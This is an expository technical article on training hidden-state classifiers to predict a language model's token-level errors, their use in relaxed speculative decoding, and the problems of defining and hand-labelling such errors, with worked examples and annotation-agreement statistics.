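# Predicting a language model's token-level errors from its hidden states, and labelling the data this needs

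## What is predicted, and how the prediction is used

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Only some tokens affect whether an answer is correct. In one school maths problem, Adlai has 2 dogs and 1 chicken, and the task is to find the total number of animal legs. A correct answer gives dogs 4 legs each, calculates 2 * 4 = 8, and adds the chicken's 2 legs to get 10. Replacing the "4" in "4 legs each" with "2" makes the final answer wrong, but replacing the "*" with "times" leaves it at 10. The automatic procedure in *AutoJudge* (Garipov, Velikonivtsev and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, labelled the "2" as harmful and the "times" as harmless.

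An error probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a token is an error, without waiting for the final answer. Its input is hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads the tokens. Papers differ on what counts as an error, but many look for critical tokens, which change the final answer or lower the chance of a correct one. Training a probe takes little compute. Labelling its training data is harder, because every token must be labelled as an error or not.

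### Hidden states and the classifier

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends the new token to the text and runs the model again.

A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one list of numbers per token position and turns it into another list. The list at one layer for one position is a hidden state (some papers call it an embedding). In Llama-3.1-405B, the large Meta model used in several of the experiments, a hidden state at the last layer has 16,384 numbers. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so that hidden state has to contain whatever information from the preceding text bears on what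 comes next.

The simplest error probe is a logistic classifier on one hidden state h:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and maps the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. A threshold turns the probability into a decision. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same classifier with the sign reversed, so its output is the probability that the token is fine, and a token passes if that probability is above 0.5.

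A model's hidden states may hold information about whether a token it has just produced is wrong. Bachmann and colleagues forced Llama-405B to begin an answer by claiming that the capital of France is Berlin, then let it continue freely. It continued, "just kidding, it's actually Paris". To write such a correction, the model must compute something after "Berlin" that it would not compute after "Paris", and a probe could detect that difference. This evidence comes from a handful of chosen prompts, so it is a reason to try a probe but doesn't show how often one would work.

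### Speculative decoding

The best-documented use of error probes is a change to speculative decoding, a way of getting text out of a large model faster. Generation with a large model is slow mainly because the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, which leaves much of its computing power idle. As Xia, Ribar and Balanca (2026), in *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding*, explain, scoring several tokens in one pass therefore often takes little longer than scoring one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, put that slack to use with two models: a small, fast draft model that proposes tokens and a large target model that checks them. Write q(x)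 for the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) for the target model's probability. One round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes a short run of tokens, one after another.
2. The target model reads the whole run in a single parallel pass and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Working from left to right, the algorithm accepts each draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). A token that the target model finds at least as likely as the draft model did always passes.
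4. At the first refusal, the algorithm discards the refused token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
5. If every draft token passes, the algorithm draws one extra token from the target model's probabilities, which the same pass has already produced.

The tokens after a rejected token must also be discarded, even if they were good, because the target model scored them with the rejected token in their context.

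For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the draft model gives "times" a probability of 0.6 and "*" 0.4, while the target model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The draft model proposes "times" 60% of the time, and the rule accepts it with probability 0.3/0.6, or one half, so "times" ends up in the text 30% of the time. When the rule rejects "times", "*" is used instead, which raises the share of "*" from 40% to 70%. These are exactly the target model's probabilities. The same holds for any pair of models, so speculative decoding changes the speed of generation without changing the distribution of the output.

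How much speed it buys depends on how often tokens pass. If each draft token passes with probability α, independently of the others, then a run of γ draft tokens yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass of the target model. With α = 0.8 and five draft tokens that is about 3.7. Drafting ten raises it only to about 4.6, and no draft length can take it past 5. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speed-up on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues got 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The technique has since spread to the DeepSeek and Qwen model families and to widely used serving software such as vLLM and SGLang, according to Xia and colleagues.

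### Why the standard rule refuses harmless wording

The acceptance rule compares two probabilities without checking meaning. In an example from *SelfJudge* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a draft that begins "It's" will probably fail if the target model strongly favours "It is a strong instrument". *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example, in which the draft is "6+1=7" but the target model would have written "6 plus 1 equals 7". The rule is stricter under greedy decoding, where a draft token passes only if it is the target model's most likely token. Any mismatch, a position where the two models prefer different next tokens, ends the run.

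Even a strong draft model does not remove this problem. Bachmann and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft full answers to questions from the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (general conversation). Under greedy decoding, Llama-405B accepted an average of only about two tokens before its first rejection.

Because GPT-4o is a closed model, the team could not run the full loop of drafting, rejecting and resuming, and counted only rejections in the opening of each answer. Two good writers probably differ most in their openings, so the figure may overstate how often rejections happen later. But two other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. In the full loop, slightly fewer tokens were accepted when Llama-405B drafted for the much smaller Llama-8B than in the usual arrangement, where Llama-8B drafts, even though Llama-405B's drafts were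 better. And when the team gave Llama-405B reviewed Wikipedia summaries as drafts, it rejected a substantial share of the tokens. Acceptance under the standard rule measures how closely a draft agrees with what the checking model would write, so good text can have a low acceptance rate.

Many of these rejections don't improve the answer. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worked answer about a potato sale that ends in 127 × 72. Standard speculative decoding rejected many of the draft model's tokens, but correcting a single digit, a 2 that should have been a 1, was enough to reach the right total of 9144.

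### Where the error probe enters

The algorithm can use an error probe to decide whether to keep a draft token that the standard rule would reject. Suppose the draft model has written "2 times 4 = 8 legs" and the target model would have written "*" instead of "times". The standard rule rejects "times" and discards the correct "4 = 8 legs" along with it. The probe predicts the chance of an error from the hidden state that the target model computed on reading "times". If that chance is low, the algorithm keeps "times" and moves on to check "4". The target model has already scored "4" with "times" before it, so nothing needs recomputing. If the draft model has instead written that dogs have "2" legs each, the probe should predict a high chance of an error, and the algorithm then replaces "2" with the target model's "4".

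The probe adds almost no computation. The parallel pass already produces the hidden states, and the probe needs only one weighted sum per token, about as much work as scoring one more vocabulary entry.

A token therefore survives if either the standard rule or the probe accepts it. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) writes this as a formula. Let j be 1 if the probe passes the token and 0 if it does not. Where the draft model gives the token more probability than the target model does, the chance of acceptance becomes

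p(x)/q(x) + (1 − p(x)/q(x)) · j

and everywhere else it is 1, as before. With j = 0 at every token this is ordinary speculative decoding. With j = 1 at every token the algorithm accepts whatever the draft model writes, and the large model might as well not be there. A useful probe has to sit between those extremes, and its two kinds of mistake do not cost the same: a false alarm wastes a little time, while a missed error goes into the answer.

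The output is no longer guaranteed to follow the target model's distribution, so someone has to measure whether quality has held up. Xia and colleagues warn that for a general-purpose model this can mean a great deal of testing across all its intended uses. Bachmann and colleagues raise another risk, which they did not investigate thoroughly: a draft model with safety problems could get tokens past the probe that the target model would never have written itself. With Llama-8B drafting for Llama-405B, their probe raised the accepted length, the average number of draft tokens kept per check, from about 6 to nearly 20.

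Top-K acceptance is a much simpler way to loosen the rule and needs no training or hidden states. It keeps a draft token if the token is among the target model's K most likely at that position. K = 1 is standard greedy checking, and K equal to the size of the vocabulary is the draft model running alone. The weakness of this method is that a wrong digit can rank second just as a harmless synonym can. It is still the baseline that a probe has to beat, because otherwise the probe adds nothing to a plain ranking of tokens. In experiments by both Bachmann and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues, top-K acceptance lost clearly more accuracy than the probe did.

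### Whose errors these are

Speculative decoding is only loosely a case of a model detecting its own errors, because the tokens being judged usually come from the small draft model, while the hidden states come from the large target model. But Garipov and colleagues feed the probe hidden states from both models, and *DIVERSED* (2026), a related method that blends the two models' predictions, also uses both.

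The distinction matters because a classifier that works on one kind of text may not work as well on another. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true sentences from false ones. With OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and sentences built mostly from reference tables, it reached 71% accuracy on topics absent from its training data. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the best result was 64%, where guessing gives about 50%. Part of the drop came from a badly placed threshold. When they reset it using 30% of those sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. So a classifier can work on a model's own text, but a threshold fitted to other text may not suit it.

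### From true sentences to critical tokens

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is an early form of the error probe. It gave one verdict per statement, and its labels took little work, since a table of chemical elements yields true sentences directly and false ones by swapping rows. Judge Decoding, in January 2025, judged single tokens instead and used the verdicts in speculative decoding. This required hand labelling: the team reviewed 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and marked where the wrong answers went wrong. Sun and colleagues cite both papers for the idea that hidden states flag errors. Most later work has tried to avoid hand labelling. AutoJudge swaps a draft token into the target model's answer, lets the target model continue from there, and checks whether the final answer changes. Yoon and colleagues instead measure how much less likely the target model's response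 becomes after the swap, which also works for tasks with no single right answer. Ziashahabi and colleagues generate several continuations, or rollouts, from each doubtful token and compare how often they succeed with and without it. Sun and colleagues, in January 2026, dropped both the labels and the trained probe, and accept or reject a token according to how far the draft and target models' probabilities diverge at that position.

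## Deciding which tokens count as errors

Work on error probes uses three definitions of an error, and a token can count as an error under one but not the others. A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark, so the choice of definition comes before the choice of classifier.

### Three definitions

A mistaken token is one that a reader would mark as stating something wrong. Bachmann and colleagues used this definition for Judge Decoding. Labelling tokens this way requires a reader who knows the subject, but it doesn't require running a model again.

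In AutoJudge, Garipov and colleagues call a draft model's token answer-changing if it leads the target model to a different final answer. To test a token, they take a response written by the target model, replace the token at one position with the draft model's, and have the target model continue from there to a new final answer. They then check whether the two answers are equivalent, treating 1.5 and 3/2 as the same and comparing programs by their test results. When the target model samples at random, they fix the random seed at the start so that each label is repeatable. However, the random numbers also depend on the preceding text, so swapping one token changes all the later draws, and the label can still depend on chance.

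A success-lowering token is one that makes a correct answer less likely on average. Ziashahabi and colleagues call it a pivot token and define it exactly (Definition 3 in their paper). Score a finished response 1 if it passes the task's test and 0 if it fails. Let U be the average score when the target model completes a response from a given point, which is its success rate from there. For a question x, the text so far y and a candidate next token c, the token c is a pivot if

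U(x, y, c) ≤ U(x, y) − ε

where ε is a tolerance of zero or more. On the right-hand side the target model chooses the next token itself. If it then succeeds 90% of the time and ε is 0.1, c is a pivot if it brings success down to 80% or less.

Answer-changing and success-lowering tokens are both critical tokens, because they are defined by their effect on the answer. A mistaken token may or may not be critical.

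### One response under all three

In the potato problem, a cooperative ships 6500 kg of potatoes, loses 150 kg to damage, and sells the rest in 50 kg bags at $72 each. The correct answer is 127 bags and $9144, and we assume the target model also gets $9144. The invented response below contains five draft tokens, in bold, that the target model would not have chosen. For simplicity, we count each number as one token.

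> After the damage, 6500 − 150 = **6450** kg are left. No, 6350 kg. The full load was 130 bags, and the damage cost 3 **kg** per bag, so 130 − 3 = 127 bags are left. They bring 127 × 72 = 127 × **9** × 8 = **9244** dollars. **Final** answer: 9244.

The success rates in the table are also invented. Each row keeps the earlier draft tokens in place.

| Draft token | Target model's choice | Mistaken | Answer-changing | Success rate before and after | Success-lowering (ε = 0.1) |
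|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6450 | 6350 | yes | no | 95% → 92% | no |
| kg | bags | yes | no | 95% → 93% | no |
| 9 | 70 | no | no | 95% → 80% | yes |
| 9244 | 9144 | yes | no | 80% → 75% | no |
| Final | Check | no | yes | 75% → 1% | yes |

No token is an error under all three definitions.

The "6450" is an error that the model corrects. Real models do this too. Bachmann and colleagues asked Llama-405B for code that doubles every number in a list, but forced its answer to start with code that tripled them. The model then subtracted the number once, giving "3 * l[i] - l[i]", which is correct. Some labelling rules for readers allow for such repairs. *InT* (2026) counts an error as critical only if it disrupts the line of reasoning and no later step corrects or disputes it. This brings the reader's label closer to the error's effect on the answer, but the label then depends on text that has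 not yet been generated when the probe has to make its prediction.

The "9" begins a correct but misleading step. Multiplying by 9 and then by 8 is a valid way to multiply by 72, but in this example the target model makes more mistakes that way than when it multiplies by 70 and by 2. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes an earlier version of the success-based definition, which covers tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of success, and notes that these tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one of its examples, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. Whether a token counts as an error because it lowers the chance of success therefore depends on the target model. The "9" might be labelled differently for a model that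 multiplies better, although a reader would still label it the same way.

The "kg" is part of bad reasoning that reaches the right number. Damage removed 3 bags, not 3 kg per bag, but 130 − 3 is 127 either way. Strong models also produce such solutions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error.

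One cause may be that the model can produce the answer without the working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that jump to the right answer without a connected argument. When the model had to answer the same kind of problem with no working, the right answer was among its top candidates 83% of the time. If the answer does not depend on the working, changing a token in the working will rarely change the answer, so even bad errors will count as harmless under both answer-based definitions.

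Ziashahabi and colleagues try to catch these cases with an extra check. When a token looks harmless, they take a typical continuation that reached the right answer, ask another language model whether the continuation's reasoning is sound, and relabel the token as a pivot if it is not. But their instructions also count self-corrected mistakes as flaws, along with irrelevant remarks such as an oven temperature in a calculation about flour. A flaw anywhere in the continuation makes the token a pivot, even if the token did not cause it. Under this check, both "6450" and "kg" could become pivots although neither lowers success by ε, so the labels no longer follow the paper's definition.

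The last two draft tokens, "9244" and "Final", are each harmless alone, but together they lead to a wrong answer. If only the product is wrong, the target model continues with "Check" and finds 9144. If only "Final" replaces "Check", the product is already right. Garipov and colleagues found that a capable target model can recover from even a serious single error, but that several errors together eventually lead to a wrong answer. When they tested tokens one at a time, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target model and Llama-3.2-1B as the draft model, they labelled fewer than 1% as important. AutoJudge therefore keeps each draft token that passes before it tests the next. In the potato response, it labels "Final" and leaves the wrong product unlabelled. The success-based definition gives the same result, since it also takes the earlier text as given. Both label the token that removed the last chance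 of recovery, even though that token may look correct to a reader.

### When the target model is wrong

AutoJudge compares the new answer with the target model's own answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 9144, but the target model would have answered 9244. A draft token that changes the answer to 9144 counts as critical, even though it corrects the mistake. A token that preserves 9244 counts as harmless, and one that leads to another wrong number counts as critical.

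This makes sense for speculative decoding, which aims to keep the target model's quality, and it means that labelling needs no answer key. But for a probe meant to detect errors, some of the labels are wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, one of Garipov and colleagues' setups reached about 84% accuracy on GSM8K even with a strict probe. If the training problems are about as hard, roughly one in six has labels that depend on a wrong answer.

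The success-based definition avoids this by using the correct answer or a test, but it can't be used to identify errors on problems the target model never solves. The success rate on such a problem is already zero, so no token can lower it, and every token in the response counts as harmless even if it is wrong.

### Does rejecting every pivot token preserve success?

Ziashahabi and colleagues support their definition with Lemma 1, which does not hold as stated. The lemma is that speculative decoding with the probe succeeds at least as often as the target model alone if the probe has perfect recall, meaning that it never misses a pivot token.

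One problem is the tolerance ε. A token that lowers the probability of success by slightly less than ε is not a pivot, so a perfect probe accepts it. With ε = 0.02, thirty accepted tokens that each lower the probability by one percentage point would reduce it from 90% to 60%. In general, K accepted tokens can lower it by almost K × ε, while the lemma guarantees no loss.

The team's rule for labelling its training data is looser still. It calls a token a pivot only if success with the token is below 0.8 times success without it. A token that lowers success from 90% to 72% is therefore accepted, and three tokens in a row that each lower it by the same proportion would take it from 90% to 46%. These are worst cases, since many accepted tokens probably don't lower success and some may raise it. But a much smaller tolerance is impractical. To keep the total loss over 200 accepted tokens within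 two percentage points, ε would have to be 0.0001, and measuring a 90% success rate with a standard error that small takes about nine million continuations per token.

Setting ε to zero stops the losses from adding up, but the "≤" in the definition then makes every neutral token a pivot, such as a synonym that leaves success exactly unchanged. A perfect probe would have to flag all of these tokens. Replacing "≤" with "<" excludes them.

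A deeper problem is that the definition concerns success averaged over many random continuations, but the proof treats each run separately. It relies on the claim that, for any fixed random seed, adding a non-pivot token never turns a success into a failure. Suppose that, out of ten seeds, seeds 1 to 7 succeed without the token and seeds 4 to 10 succeed with it. Average success is 70% both times, so the token is not a pivot, yet adding it makes seeds 1 to 3 fail.

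This alone would not refute the lemma, which only needs the average to hold. But the proof also wrongly assumes that the method never accepts a pivot. A token has to pass only one of the two checks, and the standard rule accepts some tokens that the probe flags. The following example shows that average success can fall as a result, even with ε = 0 and a perfect probe. In the example, only three tokens are possible at one position, and the target model writes everything after it.

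| Token | Target model's probability | Draft model's probability | Success rate after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |

The target model alone succeeds 0.4 × 100% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 0% = 72% of the time. C is a pivot because its success rate is 0%, but B is not, because its 80% rate is above the model's average. The probe correctly passes B and flags C. The standard rule then accepts C anyway, because both models give it the same probability. The output is B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, so the success rate falls to 0.8 × 80% = 64%.

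Standard speculative decoding would have rejected B half the time and written A instead. B is better than the target model's average choice, but always accepting it makes A, which is better still, appear less often. The output formula in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* describes the same effect in general. When the probe accepts a token to which the draft model assigns more probability than the target model does, the token appears with its draft probability. The extra probability is taken from the tokens to which the target model assigns more probability than the draft model does.

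With ε = 0 and the strict inequality, the guarantee would hold on average if the method replaced every flagged token with a fresh draw from the target model's full distribution. Accepted tokens would then do at least as well as the target model's average choice, and replacements would match it on average. The method would be somewhat slower, because it would discard flagged tokens that the standard rule now keeps. The guarantee also holds under greedy decoding, where the target model has only one possible next token, so an accepted token cannot displace a better one that the target model might have chosen. But Ziashahabi and colleagues sampled at random in their experiments, so even a perfect probe would not have guaranteed their accuracy.

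### The first error and what follows from it

In a wrong response, some of the tokens after the error usually repeat it or build on it. Suppose a response to the potato problem contains the wrong figure 6450 kg, with no later correction, and continues "6450 ÷ 50 = 129 bags". The division is correct, but the number of bags is wrong. Someone has to decide whether to label "129" as a second error.

The same question arises when labelling whole reasoning steps. Yeadon and colleagues label only the first false step, the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way. They chose the first false step over the step most responsible for the final answer because judging responsibility would add a second,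 less reliable judgement. Even the first error can be hard to find, because, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out, the first visible inconsistency may come later than its source. A reader might notice that 129 bags is too many and only then trace the mistake back to "6450".

Conventions for the later steps differ:

- In the instructions of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, a step that relies on an earlier error is itself incorrect, so "129" would count.
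- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step that only restates the current reasoning. A step that uses the error to move the argument forward is incorrect, and inherits the type of the original error. If a solution wrongly reports a dog bark and later picks an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about whether a sound is present.
- Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, avoid the question by discarding everything after the first error.

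When labelling single tokens, the choice of definition affects most of the error labels in a long wrong answer. Sun and colleagues criticise the hand labelling for Judge Decoding for marking too many tokens as errors. In an example they adapt from that work, every token from "Portugal" onwards is labelled an error, although only "Portugal" and a later "Poland" turn the answer in a wrong direction. The success-based definition rarely has this problem, because once an error has brought the chance of success close to zero, later tokens can barely lower it further.

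Labels on an error's consequences are also of limited use in speculative decoding. If the probe flags "6450", the algorithm discards the rest of the draft, including "129". The probe evaluates "129" only if it failed to flag "6450". Rejecting "129" then lets the target model write the next token, but "6450" stays in the text, and the answer will be right only if the target model later corrects it.

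## Labelling responses by hand

Much of the later work on error probes is a reaction to one small hand-labelled dataset, which Bachmann and colleagues made for Judge Decoding. It is not entirely clear from their description which tokens are labelled as errors.

### Building the dataset

The team worked in five steps:

1. They gathered questions. Some were new, and the rest came from two public datasets that the team filtered heavily: Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots, and ARC, a set of school science questions. They used none of the answers in those datasets.
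2. They had several models answer the questions, including Mistral-Large-2, Llama-8B and Llama-405B. The variety was there to help the probe accept correct answers that are worded differently from the target model's own.
3. They reviewed all the answers by hand and corrected them.
4. They marked exactly where the errors were in the wrong answers.
5. They turned the marks into token labels. Every token in a correct answer is positive, meaning acceptable. In a wrong answer, every token before the mistake is also positive, and "every mistaken token" is negative.

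This produced 500 sets, each with a question, a correct answer and a wrong answer. There were roughly 20 positive tokens for each negative one. The team trained a linear probe on about 30,000 of these tokens. Because each question has both a correct and a wrong answer, the probe can't do well just by learning which topics tend to produce errors.

The review in step 3 matters because the rule labels the whole of a correct answer as acceptable, even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked model-written solutions that reached the right answer. They found an error in 3.5% of the solutions to GSM8K's school problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems. Without the review, the rule would label many real errors in a dataset of hard problems as acceptable.

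### Which tokens are mistaken?

The phrase "every mistaken token" is ambiguous about the tokens after the first mistake, and two later papers give different interpretations. Sun and colleagues write that all tokens after an error are also negative. Garipov and colleagues write that annotators had to find "the first mismatching token" that led the draft model away from the original answer.

Anyone who tried to rebuild the dataset would get very different labels from these two descriptions. Take this invented wrong answer to the potato problem:

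> After the damage, 6500 − 150 = 6450 kg are left. That makes 6450 ÷ 50 = 129 bags.

Counting each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark as one token, it has 22 tokens.

| Reading | Tokens labelled as errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first wrong token (Garipov and colleagues) | the first "6450" | 1 |
| Every token that states something wrong | both "6450"s and "129" | 3 |
| Everything from the mistake onwards (Sun and colleagues) | the first "6450" and all that follows | 14 |

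The published figures help to choose between the readings. With 20 positives per negative, about 1,400 of the 30,000 tokens are negative, or about three per wrong answer if the team trained on all 500. Labelling a single token per wrong answer would give only 500 negatives, with 59 positives for each. Labelling everything from the mistake onwards would give far more negatives. If wrong answers were as long as correct ones and the mistake came halfway through, a quarter of all tokens would be negative, which is three positives for each negative. The reported ratio lies between these two ratios and fits the middle reading best, since a wrong name or number often takes up a few tokens.

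The 30,000 tokens average only 30 for each of the 1,000 answers, which is oddly short for models that usually write a paragraph or more. The team may have trained on part of the dataset or shortened the answers. But the argument from the ratio doesn't depend on how many answers they used. If right and wrong answers were about equally long, negative tokens made up about 10% of the tokens in wrong answers. Sun and colleagues would then be right only if the average mistake began in the last tenth of the answer. That could happen if many answers were single sentences ending in a wrong name, or if the team cut off wrong answers soon after the mistake. It is unlikely for full worked solutions, because Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of the errors in the solutions they studied came in the early steps.

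The best evidence for Sun and colleagues' reading is their "Portugal" example, adapted from the original paper. The team may well have marked long stretches as errors in some answers, but if the 20-to-1 ratio is right, such stretches were probably not typical.

Garipov and colleagues' description has a different problem, because the "first mismatching token" in an answer may be a harmless synonym. Bachmann and colleagues describe marking errors, which doesn't require comparing an answer with the target model's predictions. If the phrase loosely means the first mistake, and annotators marked all of its tokens, this reading fits the arithmetic about as well as the middle reading. We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether harmless tokens after a mistake counted as positive or were left out of training.

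Error labels often cover too many tokens when the original marks are coarse. *CORTEX* (2026), a method for detecting unsupported statements from a model's internal representations, uses two datasets, one of which has labels only for whole sentences. For that dataset, *CORTEX* counts every token in a bad sentence as an error.

### Errors the target model can't recognise

Sun and colleagues' second objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the labelling rule. People judge an answer by what they know or can look up, and the model may not contain the same information. Suppose a draft gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty, and an annotator checks the date and marks it as an error. If the target model has no information about the treaty, its hidden states may look much the same after the wrong year as after the right one. The label is correct, but the probe has nothing to learn it from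 and may pick up an accidental pattern instead.

As with labels based on a wrong target answer, how much this matters depends on what the probe is for. In speculative decoding, accepting the wrong year may do little harm, because the target model might have written a wrong one itself. For a probe meant to warn users about false statements, a miss shows a limit of the method.

Sun and colleagues do not measure how often such cases occur. They are probably uncommon in this dataset, since many of its questions are school-level and one of the target models has 405 billion parameters. They would be more common with specialist questions or a smaller target model.

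### Could a language model do the labelling?

Bachmann and colleagues marked the errors themselves because they found language models "too imprecise" at it. They give no figures for this, but they cite a similar finding in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023).

That work introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks. The test was to identify the step with the first mistake, or to recognise that there was none. The team tried three kinds of prompt: one question about the whole answer, a yes-or-no question about each step, and a request to reason about each step before judging it. GPT-4 had the best overall result, 52.9%, with yes-or-no questions.

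von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with models trained to reason at length before answering. The strongest was OpenAI's o3. The table compares it with the best result that GPT-4 achieved on each task under any of the three methods.

| Task | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 44.3% | 64.3% |
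| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 44.3% | 88.7% |

The gain is smaller than von Recum and colleagues' comparison suggests, because they use GPT-4's results from the single question about the whole answer, which gives 62.3% on shuffled objects instead of 90.7%. Even against GPT-4's best results, o3 is far ahead on arithmetic and brackets. o3 is no longer new, so current models probably do better.

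The description "too imprecise" is therefore out of date for clear-cut errors in short steps. It may still hold for single tokens, because a model can find the step that contains an error without finding the exact word. Results also depend on how clear the question is. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B labelled the steps of answers that draw on web-style searches, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 84% of the steps in a sample of 50 answers. When the researchers compared its labels with those of a stronger model, agreement was almost perfect on final answers but close to chance on reasoning steps. For those steps, the models had to decide whether a thought added "new useful information", a vaguer question than whether a sum is right. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison, so the result for them is rough.

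A team starting today could reasonably have a model propose the error locations and have people check them, but it would still need to measure how often those people were right.

### How often do annotators agree?

Bachmann and colleagues report neither an agreement figure for their dataset nor how many people marked each answer. Similar projects give some idea of what to expect.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

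κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale and works for any number of annotators.

Agreement can be almost perfect for simple material. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people without special training look for the first wrong step in each answer. Alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998 on the four tasks that people labelled. (A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task.) The researchers had chosen tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous.

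Experts often disagree about where a solution to a hard mathematics problem first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who had to pass an exam and take a tutorial. Three of them looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on 66.7% of the faulty solutions kept for GSM8K and 47.8% of those kept for Omni-MATH. Agreement was higher on solutions without errors, at 95.9% for GSM8K and 80.1% for Omni-MATH.

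These figures leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, nearly all of which the experts had failed to agree on. With those included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions. Two experts would agree more often than three, but even specialists often disagree about where the first error is in a solution to a difficult problem.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest match to token labels. Its annotators compared 17,790 model-written responses with the source texts the models had received, and marked each span (a stretch of words) that the source contradicted or didn't support. Two people labelled each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses, but only 78.8% on spans. The response-level figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if each annotator flagged 43.1% of responses, the share with a marked span in the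 finished dataset. Annotators agreed more often on whether a response contained an error than on where the error was, and a token-level probe depends on the location. High disagreement over spans is also a known problem in multilingual work.

Percentage agreement is particularly misleading for token labels because nearly all tokens are harmless. Suppose two annotators each mark 3 tokens in a 30-token answer, with only one in common. They agree on 26 of the 30 tokens (87%), but they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.26.

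Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 people with two rounds of training judged whether long source texts supported individual sentences. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore started with two annotators per sentence and added more, up to six, when they disagreed.

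Another approach is to compare each annotator with a set of trusted labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for PRM800K, OpenAI's large collection of labels for the steps in mathematical solutions. For the main phase, they admitted only people who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They then mixed 10 to 20 further test problems into each round of work and removed people whose quality had fallen too far. This keeps a large workforce consistent, but if the researchers have misjudged a step, annotators score better by making the same mistake.

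The judge dataset probably falls between these cases. Its school science questions should be easy to label, and its programming answers harder. The people who devised the rule also applied it, which helps consistency. But with only about 1,400 negative tokens, a few hundred doubtful ones would be a large share of the error examples the probe learns from.

### What the labels cost

Sun and colleagues seem to exaggerate, at least for a dataset this small, when they call hand labelling "prohibitively expensive". Niu and colleagues paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields $25 an hour. At that rate, the 8 to 10 hours that Garipov and colleagues spent on a smaller re-creation of the judge dataset would cost $200 to $250. Bachmann and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent on the original. A second annotator would roughly double the cost, but it would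 still be small compared with the cost of running a 405-billion-parameter model.

Labelling takes much more work when the material needs experts. Zheng and colleagues' annotators were slower and less accurate when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Each solution in the finished dataset took between five and six expert readings, counting those by extra annotators and those of discarded solutions. Labelling responses about code, medicine or law would probably be laborious for the same reason.

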